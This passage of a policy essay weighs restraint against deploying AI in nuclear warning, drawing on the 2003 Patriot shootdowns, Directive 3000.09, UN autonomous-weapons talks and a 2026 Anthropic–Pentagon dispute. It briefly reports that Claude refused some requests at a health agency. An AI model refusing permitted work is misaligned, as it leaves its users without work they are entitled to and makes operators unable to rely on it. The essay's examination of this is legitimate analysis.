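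The proposal would fill a gap. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) reports that participants in a February 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American guidance for assessing AI in nuclear command or comparing it with other ways of gaining time. The proposal's weakness is that Strategic Command would be judging tools it wants to use. An independent fail-safe review could check those judgements, so the two procedures would work better together than either alone.

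### How staging goes wrong

A staged plan can become a permanent commitment without anyone deciding that it should. The officers may lose skills they no longer practise. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that people who depended too much on automation would panic if it failed. The state may also retire the old displays to save money, and the officers would then have nothing to work from if the model were switched off. This is a particular danger for the United States, which is replacing much of its nuclear command equipment anyway. The workshop's participants saw the early stage of that work as an opportunity, because designers could still decide where AI belongs. At that stage, designers could also decide to keep a way of working without it.

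Officials may ignore a trigger once it becomes inconvenient. If officers in a drill pass on 1 in 15 of the model's errors, the programme's managers could call the drill unrealistic or argue that the next version will do better. They might be right, so somebody outside the programme should decide. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 lets a board waive any requirement that is not set by law, so a trigger that exists only in a programme's own plan would offer little protection.

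A pilot tool can also spread beyond its original use. An intelligence unit might start using the fusion model's scores in its daily reports, which officers might then read before a shift. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, calls this "function creep". It recommends a new review, tests and authorisation before any tool moves from a supporting task to a riskier one.

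Outsiders cannot watch a warning centre, but some of these failures leave traces in budgets, contracts and hearings.

| Failure | Signs that an outsider might see |
|---|---|
| Officers lose skills | Funding for exercises without the model shrinks or disappears |
| The state retires the old system | Maintenance contracts for the old displays end before the trial does |
| Officials ignore triggers | The plan has no published end date, or the date passes without a decision |
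| The pilot becomes permanent | Money moves from research to routine operations, or new users appear in contracts |
| A review has no effect | Legislators receive no briefing, and nobody reports which recommendations the government accepted |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation, and secrecy may hide all the signs. In June 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general completed an evaluation of whether the department could keep control of its nuclear forces after a nuclear attack, titled *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025). According to the public notice, no redacted version is available. Legislators with security clearances are therefore better placed than journalists or researchers to ask whether the old displays still work and when officers last used only those displays.

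### The cost of delay

Supporters of rapid deployment can object that a trial is also a choice, and that people may die because of it. If a rival already has new missiles, keeping the present system for two years adds 40 in a million to the chance of nuclear war each year, or 80 in a million in total. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, the delay adds 8,000 expected deaths. These figures are invented, like the others, but a real delay could also add expected deaths. They would be easy to overlook, because after a war nobody could be sure that the model would have prevented it.

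Deploying at once would cause a similar number of deaths on average if the model is flawed. Its errors in unfamiliar crises would add 30 in a million to the yearly chance of war, or an average of 6,000 deaths over the same two years. Officials who count only the deaths from delay, or only those from the model's errors, have chosen an option before comparing the risks.

The objection does show that a trial should be no longer than its tests require. It also counts against a state that calls its policy a trial but collects no evidence that could change its mind. The state can reduce the harm from waiting by making ordinary improvements, such as more sensors or training, and by agreeing to decide early if a rival deploys faster missiles. If the trial has shown by then that the model is easily deceived, the state can decide against deploying it, but will have to find the extra minutes some other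 way.

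## Whether the same reasoning holds for missile defence and autonomous weapons

Armed forces already use automated weapons that they adopted without knowing how often they would fail in combat. If unknown probabilities were enough to justify restraint, they would justify it for these weapons as well as for the fusion model. But a mistake in nuclear command could also cause a far larger and irreversible loss. Comparing nuclear command with other weapons helps to separate the case for restraint based on unknown probabilities from the case based on the scale and permanence of the loss.

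### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The American Patriot system defends bases and cities against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air and its software classifies them. The crew can approve each shot or let the system fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British inquiry, the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they had to cover many models worldwide. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that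 their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

On 2 April a Patriot battery mistook a U.S. Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that the launchers were on standby, which kept them from firing, until a superior ordered the crew to bring them to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired. The people involved thought they still had to decide whether to fire. This differs from automation bias, because nobody had to accept the machine's advice for the missile to launch.

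In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and had almost certainly destroyed at least eight. Patriot also shot down friendly aircraft, roughly one for every 20,000 of the coalition's approximately 41,000 flights. The board blamed unreliable identification equipment, poor links between systems and largely automatic operation, in which crews learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

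The military could learn this much because the failures left plenty of evidence. Investigators could question the crews, examine the classification rules and compare the two shootings with thousands of flights that had passed safely. Engineers could then narrow a rule and test it on recorded tracks. After a mistaken nuclear launch, there might be no chance to correct the system before the other side retaliated.

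However, evidence of a fault does not guarantee that it will be fixed. The second shooting came only ten days after the first. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification equipment had performed badly in training exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had corrected the problem.

Confirming from wartime records that a repair has worked also takes a long time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a repaired Patriot shoots down fewer than 1 friendly aircraft in 20,500 flights, the army would need about 61,500 flights without a friendly aircraft being shot down, or one and a half wars of the same size. It can learn faster in peacetime by counting how often the software misclassifies friendly aircraft while the launchers are off. A shadow trial of the fusion model would provide less evidence, because few alarms in a warning centre resemble a real attack.

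### Five points of comparison

The table compares AI in nuclear warning with Patriot and with autonomous weapons that seek out targets on a battlefield.

| Point | AI in nuclear warning | Patriot | Autonomous attack weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the system operates | Continuously, but serious alarms are rare | Continuously in wartime, with many aircraft to classify | Possibly thousands of attacks in one war |
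| Whether failures yield data | Minor ones do, but a mistaken launch would come too late | Yes: recorded tracks, wreckage and surviving crews | Partly: nobody may be at the scene to report who was hit |
| Greatest loss from one failure | Nuclear war | Usually an aircraft and everyone aboard | A few people, or many if all the weapons share a fault |
| Time available for people | Minutes | Seconds to a few minutes | Seconds to hours |
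| Cost of not acting | Small if enough forces would survive a first strike, possibly very large if not | A missile may hit a base or city | Higher risk to soldiers, or a military disadvantage |

A government need not avoid automation just because it cannot calculate the probability of an error. The United States keeps interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a small number of long-range missiles. It has never fired one at a real attack, so there is no combat record from which to calculate how often the system would fire by mistake. But a mistaken shot would usually just waste an expensive interceptor, unless Russia or China took it for an attack. A government could therefore reasonably automate much of such a system on evidence far too weak to justify automating a nuclear launch.

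Irreversibility alone isn't enough reason for restraint either, because almost everything a weapon does is irreversible. The crew of the Tornado that Patriot shot down can't be brought back, yet few people would conclude that an army should face ballistic missiles without Patriot. The army could still change the system before the next flight, whereas a nuclear war could destroy its ability to make such changes.

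Governments also accept some activities that could cause enormous losses, such as running nuclear reactors, when they have reasonable evidence that accidents are rare. The size of the loss matters partly because it determines how good that evidence has to be.

Suppose an automated defence saves an average of one life per use. If a failure kills 3 people, the defence does more good than harm as long as it fails in fewer than one in 3 uses, and a few dozen tests could show whether it does. If a failure kills 100 million people, the defence must fail less than once in 100 million uses, and no feasible testing could show that it does. Officials may know equally little about the exact failure rate in both cases, but this affects their decision only in the second.

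The case for restraint is therefore strongest when one failure could cause a loss that no number of successes would make up for, and testing cannot show beforehand that such a failure is rare enough.

### Directive 3000.09

The main U.S. policy on autonomous weapons is designed to produce evidence before a weapon enters service. The Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets guidelines to make failures less likely and less harmful. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is looser than requiring a person to approve each shot. Developers have to test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and test again after significant changes. A weapon should also attack only within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't,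 it should stop and request instructions.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, some weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development. A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing one of the other two. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for "urgent military need". The directive exempts some human-supervised defences from review, including those that protect crewed bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks. Patriot could therefore be exempt in its usual role, though it would still need testing.

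Outsiders can't easily tell how demanding the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019, more than six years after the directive was first issued, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. An official said in 2023 that the process had started but the details were classified.

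The directive's future is also uncertain. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise it and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or weakened commanders' judgement. Unless the Pentagon has issued a replacement, the 2023 text still applies.

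A shorter test period might be defensible for a weapon that operates often, if the first units were deployed only where a failure would do limited harm and commanders reported every error. The directive would probably not cover the fusion model, because the model informs officers and is not itself a weapon.

### Precautions in attack

The law of war also requires "precautions", but this duty differs from the precautionary principle. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the expected civilian harm is excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts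 that it must take feasible precautions.

The duty in Article 57 governs how attackers choose and check their target in a particular attack, which is meant to do harm, whereas the precautionary principle concerns whether to adopt a technology. Article 57 sets no burden of proof for new technology and can even favour AI. If an army had software that distinguished ambulances from military trucks better than its soldiers could, a commander might have to use it.

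Another rule in the treaty is closer to the precautionary principle. If attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. They therefore have to hold back even without proof that the attack would be unlawful.

The duty in Article 57 would do little to prevent a nuclear launch on a false warning, because a leader with 6 minutes to decide, as in the fusion example, can feasibly check almost nothing. The state chose the posture that leaves so little time, and it could have changed that posture long before the alarm. But Article 57 is mainly about the people planning or ordering an attack, so the state needs other reasons to prepare for a false alarm.

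### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, the organization called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules, based on elements that a group of government experts had drafted.

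The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Most countries supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations also rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". The convention works by consensus, which gives a few opponents great influence over the wording.

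Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. Both reactions are fair, since the talks now have a deadline and a task but could still end in a non-binding document.

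The arguments for a treaty on autonomous weapons depend only partly on unknown probabilities. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable, and its reasoning is close to the argument for restraint in nuclear command. It also wants to ban those that directly target people, which would apply even if a weapon's error rate were known.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

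In 2026 a developer's doubts about its own product became a reason for restraint in a public dispute. Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon with versions of Claude since 2025, on terms that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

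Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company based its limits on what it knew about how its models behaved and failed. A developer may well know of failures that a customer's tests would miss. But Anthropic also appealed to its values, so its position was not a purely technical judgement.

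The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the people they appoint should decide how to fight, within the law. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that the company could disable or alter its model during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials telephoned for permission in real time. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S* (Thayer, 2026) agreed with the Pentagon that a supplier keeping such control creates operational uncertainty. This would be a strong objection if a commander really had to wait for a company's answer mid-battle.

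On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once deployed. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

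A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that under this law it was enough that officials could reasonably fear Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation, and the government did not need to show hostile intent. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused some requests at a health agency. The California ruling describes these refusals as a problem with the commercial version that Anthropic worked promptly to resolve, so they are weak evidence about the military version.

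Both sides therefore cited the model's unreliability as a reason for restraint. Anthropic wanted to rule out one dangerous use of Claude, and the government wanted to exclude Claude from its contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge at a hearing in May called the technology "a fundamental black box". That description applies equally to competing models, so it doesn't justify the Pentagon replacing Claude with one of them. Neither ruling depended on whether any language model could safely run an autonomous weapon.

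On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Meanwhile, the designation that the appeals court had upheld remained in force, and the California court's injunction blocked the other designation.

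The state in the example should ask the fusion model's developer to list the conditions in which it expects the model to fail, and treat any warning as serious evidence. The developer has a commercial reason to understate failures, so its warnings are more credible than its reassurances. But the state should make the decision itself and be able to manage without the developer. After the president's order in February, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after U.S. nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. A warning centre could not safely pause its use of a model if it had retired its old displays.

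### Where the argument carries over

The argument for nuclear restraint applies almost unchanged to an autonomous weapon that could start a nuclear war. An underwater drone that attacked a rival's missile submarine by mistake might destroy only one vessel, but the rival could interpret the attack as the start of a first strike. The state should judge such a drone by the nuclear war it could start, even if its navy classifies it as a conventional weapon.

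The same reasoning also applies to some extent to large numbers of weapons that run the same software. Suppose an army sends out 10,000 drones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of attacking the wrong target. If the drones fail independently, about 10 will make this mistake each day. If they all share one fault that appears on 1 day in 1,000, the average is still 10 a day, but all 10,000 attack the wrong targets on the day the fault appears. Tests of single drones might not distinguish the two cases. The army could limit the damage by sending out small groups first, using different software in different units, and restricting how long and how far each drone can operate.

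The argument is much weaker for Patriot. A battery that holds fire against a real ballistic missile may let the missile hit the people the battery is defending, while a mistaken shot usually endangers one aircraft. The army can still restrain the system where waiting is less dangerous, for example by requiring a person to approve every shot at an aircraft while allowing automatic fire at ballistic missiles. That rule would not have saved the F/A-18, which the software misclassified as a ballistic missile, so the army would also have to improve the classification.
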